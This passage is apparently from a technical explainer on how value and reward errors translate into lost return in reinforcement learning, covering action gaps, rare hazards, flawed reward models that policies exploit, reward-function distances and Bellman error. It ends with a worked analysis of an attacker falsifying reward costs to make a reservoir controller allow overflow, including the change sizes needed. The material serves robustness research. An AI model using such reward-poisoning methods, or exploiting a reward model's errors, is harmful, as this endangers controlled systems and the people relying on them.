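Suppose the tank's meter reads 0.25 too low for venting and 0.25 too high for holding, so both actions appear to earn 0.75. If either error grows, the controller holds at every step and loses 50, which is again what the bound allows.

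So a value error of 0.25 and a steady reward bias of 0.25 can lose the same amount of return, but they produce very different value tables. With the biased meter, both action values fall to 75, so the value of venting is wrong by 25. For an error of this size, the value bound limits the loss to 5,000, although no policy for the tank can lose more than 50. The bound is this loose because it covers cases where one estimate is 25 too high and the other is 25 too low. The biased meter cannot cause such errors because venting and holding lead back to the same state, so it lowers both values together and changes the difference between them by only 0.5.

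The reward bound therefore suits a faulty meter, and the value bound suits a neural network that fits its data imperfectly. Singh and Yee also cover a controller with both problems. If its state values are within *e* of the correct ones and its predicted rewards are within *d* of the true ones, it loses at most (2γ*e* + 2*d*)/(1 − γ).

Even the reward bound gives no information once *d* reaches half the range of the true rewards. In the first section, the tank's meter read 0.6 too high for holding. The bound for that error is 120, but the loss cannot exceed 50 because the true rewards range only from 0.5 to 1.

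More training does not remove a loss that comes from wrong rewards. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, constructs a three-step task in which the controller predicts two rewards wrongly, each by η, but fits its value estimates perfectly and makes no other error. Its loss stays close to 2γη however long it trains. The wrong predictions lead it to choose badly late in the task. Its value estimates correctly reflect the resulting low return, so at the start it avoids the route that would have been best if it had chosen well later.

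### Why many wrong choices are cheap

The worst cases above depend on a close match between the task and the error. Li points out that the two-state example changes with *e*. A smaller error requires a new task in which moving is only slightly better than staying. In a real task, the gaps between actions are fixed. In the tank, the loss drops from 50 to zero once both errors are below 0.25, half the gap.

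Small errors in the reward signal may be nearly harmless. They can reverse a choice only where two actions have nearly equal expected returns, so the wrong action loses little return.

Farahmand made this argument precise for tasks with two actions. The theorem needs an assumption about how often small gaps occur. Let *g*(*s*) be the action gap in state *s*, and suppose one observes the optimal controller at a random moment in a long run. The assumption is that, for every *t* > 0,

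$$P\bigl(0<g(s)\le t\bigr)\;\le\;c\,t^{\zeta}.$$

The constant *c* sets the scale, and ζ describes how quickly gaps become rarer as they shrink. Exact ties don't count because both actions are then equally good. If ζ = 0 and *c* = 1, the assumption is always true. If ζ = 1, the limit on how common gaps below 0.01 can be is a tenth of the limit for gaps below 0.1.

An error of *e* can cause a loss only in states with a gap of at most 2*e*. The controller is in such a state at most a fraction *c*(2*e*)^ζ of the time, and it loses at most 2*e* there. Multiplying the two and adding up over time gives Farahmand's bound:

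$$\text{loss}\;\le\;2^{1+\zeta}\,c\,C\,e^{1+\zeta}.$$

*C* accounts for the learned controller visiting different states from the optimal one. At each future step, a controller's ratio for a state is how often it is in that state divided by how often the optimal controller is there. *C* is the discounted sum of the largest ratio at each step, for the controller that makes this sum largest. If every ratio is 1, *C* = 1/(1 − γ).

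Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10, so that ζ = 1 and *c* = 0.1, and let *C* be 100. With *e* = 0.25, the classical bound is 50 and Farahmand's is 2.5. If the values are ten times more accurate, so that *e* = 0.025, the classical bound falls tenfold to 5 and Farahmand's falls a hundredfold to 0.025.

Farahmand's 500-state chain from the previous section behaved much like this. After *k* rounds of recalculating the table, the largest value error had fallen in proportion to 0.95^*k*. Earlier theory suggested that the loss would fall at the same rate, but it fell faster, roughly as 0.95^(1.85*k*), so it was roughly proportional to the error raised to the power 1.85.

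Hu, Kallus and Uehara extended the result to any finite number of actions in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They expect ζ to be about 1 in most tasks with continuous states. A task with finitely many states has a smallest nonzero gap, so the loss disappears once the error is small enough. They also simulated a task with a two-dimensional state and two actions, in which the controller learned from 64 to 512 recorded steps. Over 70 runs at each size, the loss fell roughly as *n*^(−0.96), where *n* is the number of recorded steps. Earlier theory guaranteed only *n*^(−0.5). Doubling the data therefore nearly halved the loss, whereas the older rate would have cut it by 29%.

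The gap argument cannot yield a much stronger guarantee than this. For every positive ζ, Kolomeytsev constructs a task in which the loss from a single round of choices, averaged over states, is exactly proportional to *e*^(1+ζ).

Many controllers choose from a continuous range, such as a valve opening between 0 and 100%. A slightly different opening has almost the same value, so there is almost never a gap between the best action and the rest. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) shows that the loss can still shrink faster than the value error if the error varies smoothly from one action to the next. Suppose an opening *u* has value −(*u* − *u*\*)², where *u*\* is the best opening, and the error in the estimate rises steadily by 0.1 per unit of *u*. The controller then chooses an opening 0.05 too large and loses only 0.0025.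 If the error instead jumped irregularly between −0.1 and 0.1, the choice could lose up to 0.2. The paper also shows that smooth errors arise under mild conditions in models of inventory control and service allocation.

### When small losses add up

A wrong choice between nearly tied actions loses little return only if the controller doesn't keep facing such choices. In the tank, the gap is 0.5 and the values are about 100, which looks like a near-tie. But the tank has only one state, so the controller faces this choice at every step and loses half its return. This is consistent with Farahmand's theorem, because the gap is never larger than 0.5 and the theorem's assumption therefore offers no protection once the errors exceed 0.25.

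When a controller decides more often, each wrong action loses less return, but the total loss from choosing wrongly throughout does not shrink. At 100 decisions per second, a controller that holds throughout still loses half the return, because it makes 100 times as many wrong choices as it would at one decision per second.

For tasks without discounting that end at a goal, Hansson and Wahlberg show that the total loss is exactly the expected sum of what each chosen action loses. An error near a busy doorway therefore counts each time the robot passes, and value errors that affect only places the robot never goes near lose no return. To show how large repeated losses can get, they construct a chain of states in which the controller can always finish the task without penalty or continue with a penalty just below 2*e*. Value errors of *e* in opposite directions make continuing look better in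 every state, so the controller takes a penalty of almost 2*e* at each step until the chain ends.

Without discounting, a modest value error can even stop a controller from ever finishing its task. In another of their examples, a robot is two moves from its goal and tries to reach it in as few steps as possible. The correct estimates of the remaining time are 2 steps from the first position and 1 from the second. Suppose the robot estimates both as 1.5. From the first position, moving on and staying put then both appear to take 2.5 steps in total, and a robot that breaks the tie by staying never arrives. Hansson and Wahlberg prove that this cannot happen in such minimum-time tasks if every error is below one half. If the best expected time is 20 steps, an error of at most 0.02 guarantees an expected time below 21 steps, while the same bound for an error of 0.4 guarantees only that the expected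 time is at most 100.

Discounting keeps the loss finite, but it can also make the loss from a complete failure small. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss of return need not mean that the controller has nearly succeeded. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and γ is 0.9. The discounted reward is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a controller that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

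Another weakness is that Farahmand's assumption covers only the gaps in states that the optimal controller visits, and wrong actions can lead elsewhere. If the learned controller can reach a state that the optimal one never visits, *C* is infinite and the theorem gives no limit on the lost return. This is a serious restriction for safety, since a good reactor controller avoids overheating and its usual states provide little information about the gaps near a critical temperature. *C* is unnecessary if one counts near-ties along the learned controller's own path, as *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) does, but the engineer then has to know how common near-ties are on a path that depends on the errors themselves.

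### Hazards that leave little or no gap

A wrong choice between nearly tied actions loses little return if their correct values are nearly tied, but a tie in the observed values can hide a large true gap. Suppose a plant has two settings, "gentle" and "harsh". Both earn 1 per step, but each use of the harsh setting also causes wear that no sensor records and that should subtract 5 from the reward. The true gap is 5 but the observed gap is zero, so any tiny bonus or error can make the controller choose the harsh setting at every step and lose 5 / 0.01 = 500. The half-gap rule still holds, but it gives no protection here because leaving out the wear makes the value of the harsh setting wrong by 5, which is the whole true gap.

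A rare hazard is harder to deal with, because its gap is small even when the reward includes it. Suppose now that the harsh setting causes no wear, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each use of causing an accident. The accident costs 1,000, and afterwards the plant is repaired and carries on. The expected cost is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 1{,}000=0.1$$

per use. The correct action values are 100 for the gentle setting and 99.9 for the harsh one. Errors of just over 0.05, or about one part in 2,000, can reverse the choice.

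If the controller then always uses the harsh setting, it loses 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, so it keeps 90% of the best possible return. At one decision per second, it also causes an accident about every 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

Leaving this accident out of the reward changes the mean reward by only 0.1. Some controllers make a similar omission when they plan, by assuming that the disturbance takes a typical value instead of averaging over all possible outcomes. Hansson and Wahlberg show that this adds at most 2δ to the loss at each step, where δ is now the most that the assumption changes any expected value. In the plant, the typical outcome is no accident and δ is about 0.1, so by this measure ignoring the accident is a minor approximation.

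Learning from experience has the same difficulty. After 1,000 uses of the harsh setting, there is about a 90% chance that no accident has happened yet. Until one does, the rewards from the two settings look the same. Increasing the penalty from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would widen the correct gap from 0.1 to 100, but it would not change the rewards the controller receives before the first accident.

### Expected return or a limit on accidents

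Small repeated losses and wear that no sensor records both reduce the true expected return, so they are evidence against the claim that small errors are harmless, even if expected return is the only standard. The rare accident is evidence against it only if one rejects that standard. If 1,000 expresses the full harm of an accident, the harsh setting lowers expected return by only 0.1 per use, and choosing it is a small mistake.

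Choosing the harsh setting need not be a mistake. If it earned 1.2 per step instead of 1, its expected reward after accounting for accidents would be 1.1. A controller with perfect values would then use it at every step and cause just as many accidents. If that is unacceptable, the problem is the objective, and more accurate values will not fix it.

One response is to replace the expected return with a criterion that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a version of Q-learning that maximises the lowest possible return. In the plant where both settings earn 1, this widens the gap between them from 0.1 to 1,000, so small value errors no longer change which setting is chosen. However, the worst case is the same whether an accident has a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. If every available action could lead to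 the same accident, the criterion ranks a safe action no higher than a reckless one.

Other criteria lie between the average and the worst case. One is the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. In the harsh setting, accidents make up one hundredth of those outcomes, so the gap is about 10. Heger (1996) extended the analysis of value errors to worst-case tasks in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same limit of 2γ*e*/(1 − γ) for a broad family of risk-sensitive criteria. For these criteria, the limit applies to the risk-adjusted value, which still combines production and accidents in a single number.

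A *constrained decision process* keeps them separate by giving each step both a reward and a cost, which in the plant could be 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise. The controller maximizes return among the policies whose expected cost stays within a budget. Suppose the harsh setting earns a reward of 1.2 and the budget is one accident per 100,000 steps, which allows the controller to use the harsh setting in only one step out of ten. If it picks those steps at random, its expected return from production is 102, compared with 120 if it always used the harsh setting. The engineer gives up 18 units of return for a tenfold reduction in accidents, and raising the reward for production cannot make the controller exceed the budget.

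The budget applies to the average, so it can still permit a run with several accidents. Engineers who need a stronger condition, such as Bloor and colleagues' limit on the probability of leaving the safe region at each moment, have to impose that instead. With either constraint, the controller needs to know how likely an accident is. If it learns this from its own experience, it may well conclude after 1,000 uses that the harsh setting is safe, and the constraint will then allow that setting. If the engineers already know the risk, they can remove the harsh setting from the list of actions, so that no value error can make the controller choose it.

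## Why can a reward estimate that is accurate on average produce a bad policy?

The reward bound in the previous section depends on the largest reward error, which engineers rarely know. When they train a *reward model*, a program that learns to predict rewards from recorded examples, they usually report its average error on further examples. That average can be tiny even if a few predictions are badly wrong. A controller that maximises the predicted reward tends to choose the actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

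### A rare action with a large error

Suppose the tank has a third action, "flush", with a true reward of −10. The engineers record operators who vent in about half of all steps, hold in the other half, and flush once in 10,000 steps. From these records the reward model learns the correct rewards for venting and holding, 1 and 0.5. It has almost no data on flushing and predicts a reward of +2. Its mean absolute error is

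$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times|2-(-10)| = 0.0012.$$

A controller trained on the predictions flushes at every step, because flushing has the highest predicted reward, 2. Its predicted return is 200, but its true return is −10 / 0.01 = −1,000, whereas venting would earn 100. This result is consistent with the bound, which limits the lost return to 2,400 because the largest error is 12. The limit would be 0.24 if the largest error were 0.0012.

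The faulty prediction matters more often after training. The operators flushed in one step out of 10,000, but the controller flushes in every step, a change researchers call *distribution shift*. The average error on the controller's steps is therefore 12. A second test on the operators' data may also miss the problem, because a fresh sample of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no flush, in which case the measured error is zero.

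The direction of the error also matters. If the model predicted −22 for flushing, its average error would still be 0.0012, but the controller would never flush and would lose nothing.

### Reward models that pass their tests

Learned rewards have failed in this way in experiments. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of behaviours. The models predicted new comparisons about as accurately as those in the training data, but policies trained with these models earned very little true reward, and faulty policy training was not the cause.

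A reward model can make errors about events that aren't rare. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, scored each attempt from camera images. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, which is barely better than chance. Most failed attempts achieved little and scored low, so the 85% mainly reflected those.

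Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record.

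An engineer who checked only the reward model's overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would not have noticed the problem. Opening the wrong drawer became more common because it scored well above the failures it replaced, though not above success. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

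Average error can help to choose between reward models, but a low average error does not rule out a particular kind of failure. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a reward model from different stages of its training on three simulated tasks. Versions with a lower mean absolute error on new attempts tended to produce more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. But when Luo and colleagues used RoboReward-8B, a finished model from the same project, on the drawer task, success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6.

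### What a low average error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when low average error guarantees low regret. They put both quantities on a common scale:

- The error ε is the mean absolute error on the data, divided by the range of the true rewards.
- The regret *L* is the lost return, divided by the difference between the returns of the best and worst policies. The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1.

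A data distribution is *safe* for a given ε and *L* if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below *L*. Fluri and colleagues proved that any distribution is safe for a small enough ε, provided that it includes every state-action pair with some positive probability. It is enough that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot p_{\min}\cdot L,$$

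where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest pair. This probability matters because an average error of ε allows an error of ε/$p_{\min}$ on that pair alone.

In the tank, the rewards span a range of 11, the returns span a range of 1,100, and $p_{\min}$ is 0.0001. With *L* = 1, the condition rules out only the worst policy, which is to flush at every step. Even this requires ε below 0.00007, which corresponds to a mean absolute error below about 0.0008, and the reward model's error is 0.0012. Guaranteeing a regret below 1% of the range of returns would require a mean absolute error below 0.000008.

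This is stricter than necessary for the tank. The controller flushes only if the predictions are wrong by at least 11, which requires an average error of at least 0.0011. But Fluri and colleagues show that, in general, the formula cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. A realistic task also has far more state-action pairs than the tank, so its rarest pair is usually much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

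In practice, engineers accept a reward model once its scaled error is below some fixed level ε. Fluri and colleagues proved that a data distribution is unsafe under this rule if some policy has a regret of at least *L* and its state-action pairs have a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can predict the reward correctly for all other pairs and still make this policy look best. Flushing meets the condition because its probability is 0.0001, which is less than the model's scaled error of 0.0012 / 11, or about 0.00011.

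Recording more steps from the same operators would not change these proportions. If the engineers instead made flushing a third of the data, an average error of 0.0012 would mean an error of at most 0.0036 on flushing.

This remedy fails when a task has too many bad policies that don't overlap. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a task has more than 100 bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair. The state-action pairs of at least one of them must then make up less than 1% of the data, so every possible data distribution is unsafe.

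These are worst-case results. Lukas Fluri points out in a summary on the forum LessWrong that a distribution counts as unsafe if a single harmful reward model exists, however unlikely training is to produce it. How often these worst cases explain failures in practice is still unknown.

### What a penalty for leaving the reference policy changes

Designers often penalise a controller for departing from a *reference policy*, such as the behaviour of the operators. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the tank, the best policy under this penalty chooses each action *a* with probability

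$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is how often the operators choose the action, $\hat r(a)$ is its predicted reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

| Penalty weight β | Steps spent flushing | True return |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | −1,000 |
| 0.1 | 81% | −795 |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 67 |
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 87 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 81 |
| Operators' own policy | 0.01% | 75 |

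A suitable penalty makes the faulty reward model useful, because the controller then vents more than the operators do and rarely flushes. But with a weight of 0.2, the controller does worse than the operators, even though it flushes in fewer than 3% of steps.

Fluri and colleagues proved that a low enough average error guarantees a better policy than the reference, unless the reference is already optimal once the penalty is included. But for any fixed error and penalty weight, some data distributions are still unsafe. For example, suppose the tank's operators flush only once in 100,000 steps. An average error of 0.0012 then allows an error of 120 on flushing, so the predicted reward could be 110. With β = 0.5, the penalty for always flushing is 0.5 × ln(100,000), or about 5.8 per step, which is far too small to offset that reward.

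Making an action ten times rarer multiplies the permitted error by ten but adds only about 2.3β to the penalty. This argument holds only if predicted rewards have no upper limit. If the engineers capped them at 2, an error of 120 would be impossible.

Fluri and colleagues also proved a version for language models trained on human preferences with a KL penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies policies of the same form. It argues that prediction error on the reference data is not enough to judge a reward model, and it measures the true reward that the resulting policy earns.

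### Which errors matter during training

The results of Fluri and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. Real training stops earlier, and may stop before a rare error has any effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the 2026 analysis of policy gradient methods, works out which errors affect the policy along the way. In its simplest case, the policy keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. The score of action *a* grows at the rate

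$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(\hat r(a)-\hat V\bigr),$$

where $\hat V$ is the average predicted reward under the current policy.

If the controller starts from the operators' behaviour, $\hat V$ is about 0.75. The score for venting initially grows at 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the score for flushing at 0.0001 × 1.25 = 0.000125, a thousand times more slowly. The controller therefore first learns to vent, and the overestimate has little effect for a long time.

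The paper proves more generally that if the predicted and true rewards differ only for actions that are improbable enough at the start, policies trained on either reward stay close together up to any chosen training time. The required initial probability falls exponentially as training time increases. The error is therefore harmless if training stops early enough, which is consistent with the results of Fluri and colleagues for fully trained policies. Q-learning lacks this protection because it ranks actions by their estimated values, however rarely the operators used them.

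Errors on actions with a predicted reward below $\hat V$ are usually harmless too, since those actions lose probability anyway. For example, predicting −5 for flushing would be wrong by 5 but would do no harm.

Some errors even speed up learning. In one simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the policy started out much more likely to produce the mediocre output, training stalled on it. When the mediocre output's reward was changed to −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is unlikely enough at the start. For the same reason, giving a mediocre reward to a bad but common output can do harm even if the best output still has the highest reward.

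These proofs assume a single input, exact gradients and policies whose scores are linear in fixed features. To test the ideas more broadly, the researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Engineers usually judge reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of examples in which the preferred answer gets the highest score. The researchers adjusted this measure to ignore mistakes in which all the worse answers score below the language model's average. The adjusted measure was usually a better predictor of how much training improved the language model, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving improbable answers less weight did not consistently improve the predictions, so errors on those answers were probably not the main reason ranking accuracy predicts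 improvement poorly.

A further experiment tested rewards for partial success. A language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. If it initially met one constraint much more often than the other, a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met could lead it to learn only the easier one. In that case, rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy at the start, both kinds of reward tended to work.

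### Errors in what the decision depends on

Average error can also mislead when a controller plans ahead with a *world model*, a program that predicts the next state. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a simulated room of 8 × 8 squares. An agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers described each state. Six mattered to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six did not, such as the position of a randomly moving object.

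One study compared 55 world models with the same planner. Seven were trained neural networks, and the other 48 had controlled amounts of noise added to the relevant and irrelevant numbers. Total prediction error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with the planner's success, compared with −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone. Two models with nearly identical total errors, 0.151 and 0.152, had success rates of 97% and 37%. The first had noise only on irrelevant numbers and did as well as a perfect model.

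Which numbers are relevant depends on the task. In a second task, a colour that had been irrelevant showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. Noise on the colour now lowered success from 97% to 82%. A model with noise on a number that was still irrelevant succeeded 97% of the time, even though its total error was slightly larger.

One of the networks failed much as the tank's reward model does. It was trained on 12,000 random steps, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it did not predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up. The door therefore never opened in the planner's simulations, and the agent never reached the goal.

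This evidence is limited because the high correlation comes mostly from the 48 models with artificial noise. Among the seven trained networks, neither measure gave a reliable ranking. A network trained only on the relevant numbers had the lowest relevant error of all but succeeded in only 4% of attempts, because its predictions drifted away from its training data. The researchers also knew in advance which numbers mattered, and they failed when they tried to estimate this from data.

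### Distances between reward functions

When researchers know the true reward, as they do in a benchmark, they can compare it with a learned reward without training a policy. The average difference between the two is a poor measure of whether they favor the same actions. Doubling every reward can make this difference large without changing which actions are best. If all the rewards are very small, reversing their signs produces only a small difference but reverses every preference.

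Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores harmless changes. It first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards, and then computes their correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

This distance between two reward functions is 0 if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 if they are exact opposites. In the tank, the distance between the true and predicted rewards is 0.23 when the coverage distribution is the operators' data, and 0.98 when all three actions have equal weight.

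Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret is at most a constant times *K* × *D*. To define *K*, they compare how often an optimal policy for either reward uses a transition with how often that transition occurs under the coverage distribution, and *K* is the largest such ratio. In the operators' data, a rare action raises *K* to 10,000, which weakens this guarantee too.

Gleave and colleagues tested their measure of the distance between a learned reward and the true reward in a simulated maze, where a policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19. Policies trained on two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 had returns of −5.47 and −5.57, while those trained on two at 0.572 and 0.776 had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the measure fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it is higher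 than at the goal. With data from random movement, its distance was 0.017, less than that of any learned reward, but the policy trained on it had a return of −30.4. Adding an expert's movements to the random data raised the distance to 0.397, which revealed the fault.

Later measures took the effects of actions into account. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists DARD, from 2022, and then STARC, a family of distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues developed in *STARC* (2023). STARC removes shaping and any differences that average out over the possible next states, then rescales both rewards before comparing them. Skalse and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret, as a share of the range of returns, is bounded above and below by multiples of the STARC distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case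 regret, which is not true of a small EPIC distance.

Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks. The distance between two rewards had a correlation with regret of 0.778 when measured with EPIC, 0.782 with DARD and 0.856 with the comparable version of STARC. In a larger simulation, where they had to estimate STARC from samples, the estimates ranked the rewards as expected but put two equivalent rewards about 0.9 apart.

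These distances require the true reward, so they are more useful for testing reward-learning methods than for checking a controller whose true reward nobody can write down. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a different score, TAC, which compares how the learned and true rewards rank whole trajectories. TAC doesn't require training policies, but it also needs the true reward, along with many diverse trajectories.

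### Why Bellman error can mislead

Singh and Yee's check in the previous section recalculates each estimate once and measures how much it changes. For an action value, this change is called the *Bellman error*. If it is zero for every state-action pair, the values are correct for the rewards used. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that values with a small Bellman error can still be far from correct.

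One reason is that errors cancel. In the tank example for that check, an estimate that was wrong by 1 changed by only 0.01, because the estimate and its target were wrong by almost the same amount. If each value is instead 1 too high or too low at random, the average Bellman error is about 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

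Missing data cause a worse problem. If a state's value depends on a later step that is not in the data, a learner can choose that step's value to make the Bellman error zero, however wrong both values are. Fujimoto and colleagues showed this using a simulated humanoid robot and data from a very noisy version of the policy under evaluation. Minimising Bellman error directly gave a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but the estimated values were wrong by 63% of the average true value. Repeatedly fitting the estimates to fixed targets gave a Bellman error of 484 but a value error of only 10%. When the data came from the policy itself, Bellman error tracked value error well among networks trained by the same method.

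These experiments measured only how well a method estimates the return of a fixed policy. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) studied the choice between policies directly. It identified conditions under which Bellman error is a good way to select policies from recorded data, and developed a more accurate way to estimate that error, which performed well in tests including Atari games.

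Bellman error, like Singh and Yee's check, cannot reveal a wrong reward. The controller that flushes at every step has zero Bellman error because its values fit the predicted rewards exactly.

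## What happens when the reward data of a controller are falsified?

An attacker who can change a controller's rewards can search for the errors that do the most damage, including the worst cases in the previous sections, which may seldom arise by accident. The size of the change needed depends on the system. In one simulated reservoir, the reported costs have to be wrong by more than 40% of their range before the controller learns to let the water overflow, whereas in one simulated vehicle, changing the recorded rewards by less than 1% moves the place where the vehicle stops.

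### A reservoir with one valve

In their 2019 paper on falsified costs, Huang and Zhu model a hydroelectric reservoir. A Q-learning controller opens or shuts a single valve that sends water through a turbine. The reservoir has three possible water levels, and the weather makes changes between them partly random. The model uses costs instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better, and a negative cost is income from electricity. With the model's discount factor of 0.8, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 5.

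| Water level | Valve | Chance that the next level is highest / middle / lowest | Cost | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Shut | 100% / 0 / 0 | 30 | 8.71 |
| Highest | Open | 30% / 70% / 0 | −5 | −26.61 |
| Middle | Shut | 60% / 40% / 0 | 6 | −15.48 |
| Middle | Open | 10% / 20% / 70% | −10 | −27.19 |
| Lowest | Shut | 10% / 50% / 40% | 0 | −19.12 |
| Lowest | Open | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0 | −15.30 |

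The learned action values are costs, so the controller picks the action with the lower value at each water level. It opens the valve at the highest and middle levels and shuts it at the lowest to store water, which is the safe policy. The cost of 30 represents the danger of overflow, because a full reservoir with its valve shut stays full.

The attacker wants the controller to keep the valve shut at the highest level and to act as before at the other two. Huang and Zhu assume that the attacker always reports the same false cost for the same action at the same level. Q-learning then converges to the values that are correct for the false costs, so the attacker only has to choose costs that make the target policy optimal.

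Let *V*†(*s*) be the total cost of following the target policy from level *s*, calculated from the false costs $\tilde c$. The controller learns the target policy if and only if

$$\tilde c(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b)\,V^\dagger(s')\;>\;V^\dagger(s)$$

for every level *s* and every action *b* that the target policy does not take there. The left-hand side is the cost of departing from the target policy once and then returning to it. In other words, every single departure has to look more expensive than staying with the policy. If no single departure pays, no series of departures pays either. The false costs enter this condition only through sums, so an attacker who knows the transition table can find the smallest sufficient change with standard optimisation software.

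### How large the false costs have to be

Huang and Zhu first derive a limit below which the attack must fail. At the highest level, the two learned values are 35.32 apart. By the half-gap rule, at least one of them has to move by 17.66 or more for the controller to switch to shutting the valve. If no cost changes by more than *d*, the smoothness bound says that no value moves by more than 5*d*. The attacker must therefore change at least one cost by 17.66 / 5 = 3.532 or more. Huang and Zhu call the set of smaller changes the *robust region*.

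Comparing the two policies directly gives a much higher limit. Keeping the valve shut at the highest level for ever costs 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150, and the safe policy costs −26.61 from the same level. If no reported cost is wrong by more than *d*, the total for each policy moves by at most 5*d*. For the target policy to look better, the attacker needs

$$150-5d<-26.61+5d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d>17.66.$$

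A change just above 17.66 is also enough if the attacker subtracts it from the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level and adds it to every other cost. With a change of 18, shutting the valve at that level appears to cost 60 in total and opening it about 62, while the choices at the lower levels stay the same.

The published radius of 3.532 is therefore safe, but too conservative by a factor of five. Shutting the valve leaves the water at the same level, so most of the effect of a false cost cancels, as it did in the tank. This limits the change in the gap between the two values to 2*d*.

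An attacker who can falsify only the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level must make an even larger change. The attacker must lower that cost from 30 to below −5.32, a drop of more than 35.32, before shutting the valve forever looks better than the safe policy.

These margins protect the controller against one mistake. At the lowest level the values are only 3.82 apart, and by the same calculation, changing each cost by about 1.91 makes the controller learn to leave the valve open there. The reservoir then stays at its lowest level and earns nothing. Overflow is harder to cause because the designers gave it a cost of 30. In some later examples Huang and Zhu use 9 instead, which would lower the threshold for overflow from 17.66 to 7.16.

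### Changing the action at one level from another

An attacker can cause a wrong action at one level by falsifying the cost at another. Huang and Zhu changed one cost at a time and found that a false cost at the middle level could make the controller open the valve at the lowest level.

The transition table shows why. Storing water at the lowest level brings no immediate reward, but the water later rises to the middle level, where opening the valve brings a reward of 10 (a cost of −10). If the attacker raises the reported cost of opening the valve at the middle level from −10 to anything above about 1.4, the controller stops storing water at the lowest level and leaves the valve open there, although every cost it observes at that level is correct. It still opens the valve at the middle level, so the falsified cost changes only its action at the lowest level.

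False costs at the highest level can have the same effect. Suppose the attacker reports a cost of 9 for shutting the valve there and 40 for opening it. The controller then shuts the valve at the highest level and opens it at the other two. The reported costs of a full reservoir are so high that the controller keeps the reservoir empty to avoid the risk of filling it.

Huang and Zhu prove more generally that, for some systems, an attacker who can falsify costs in only a few states can still teach the controller a given policy, whatever the true costs are elsewhere. Whether this is possible depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. An engineer who checks the reward sensor only in the dangerous states may therefore miss false readings in other states that lead the controller to act dangerously.

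### Falsifying a set of records

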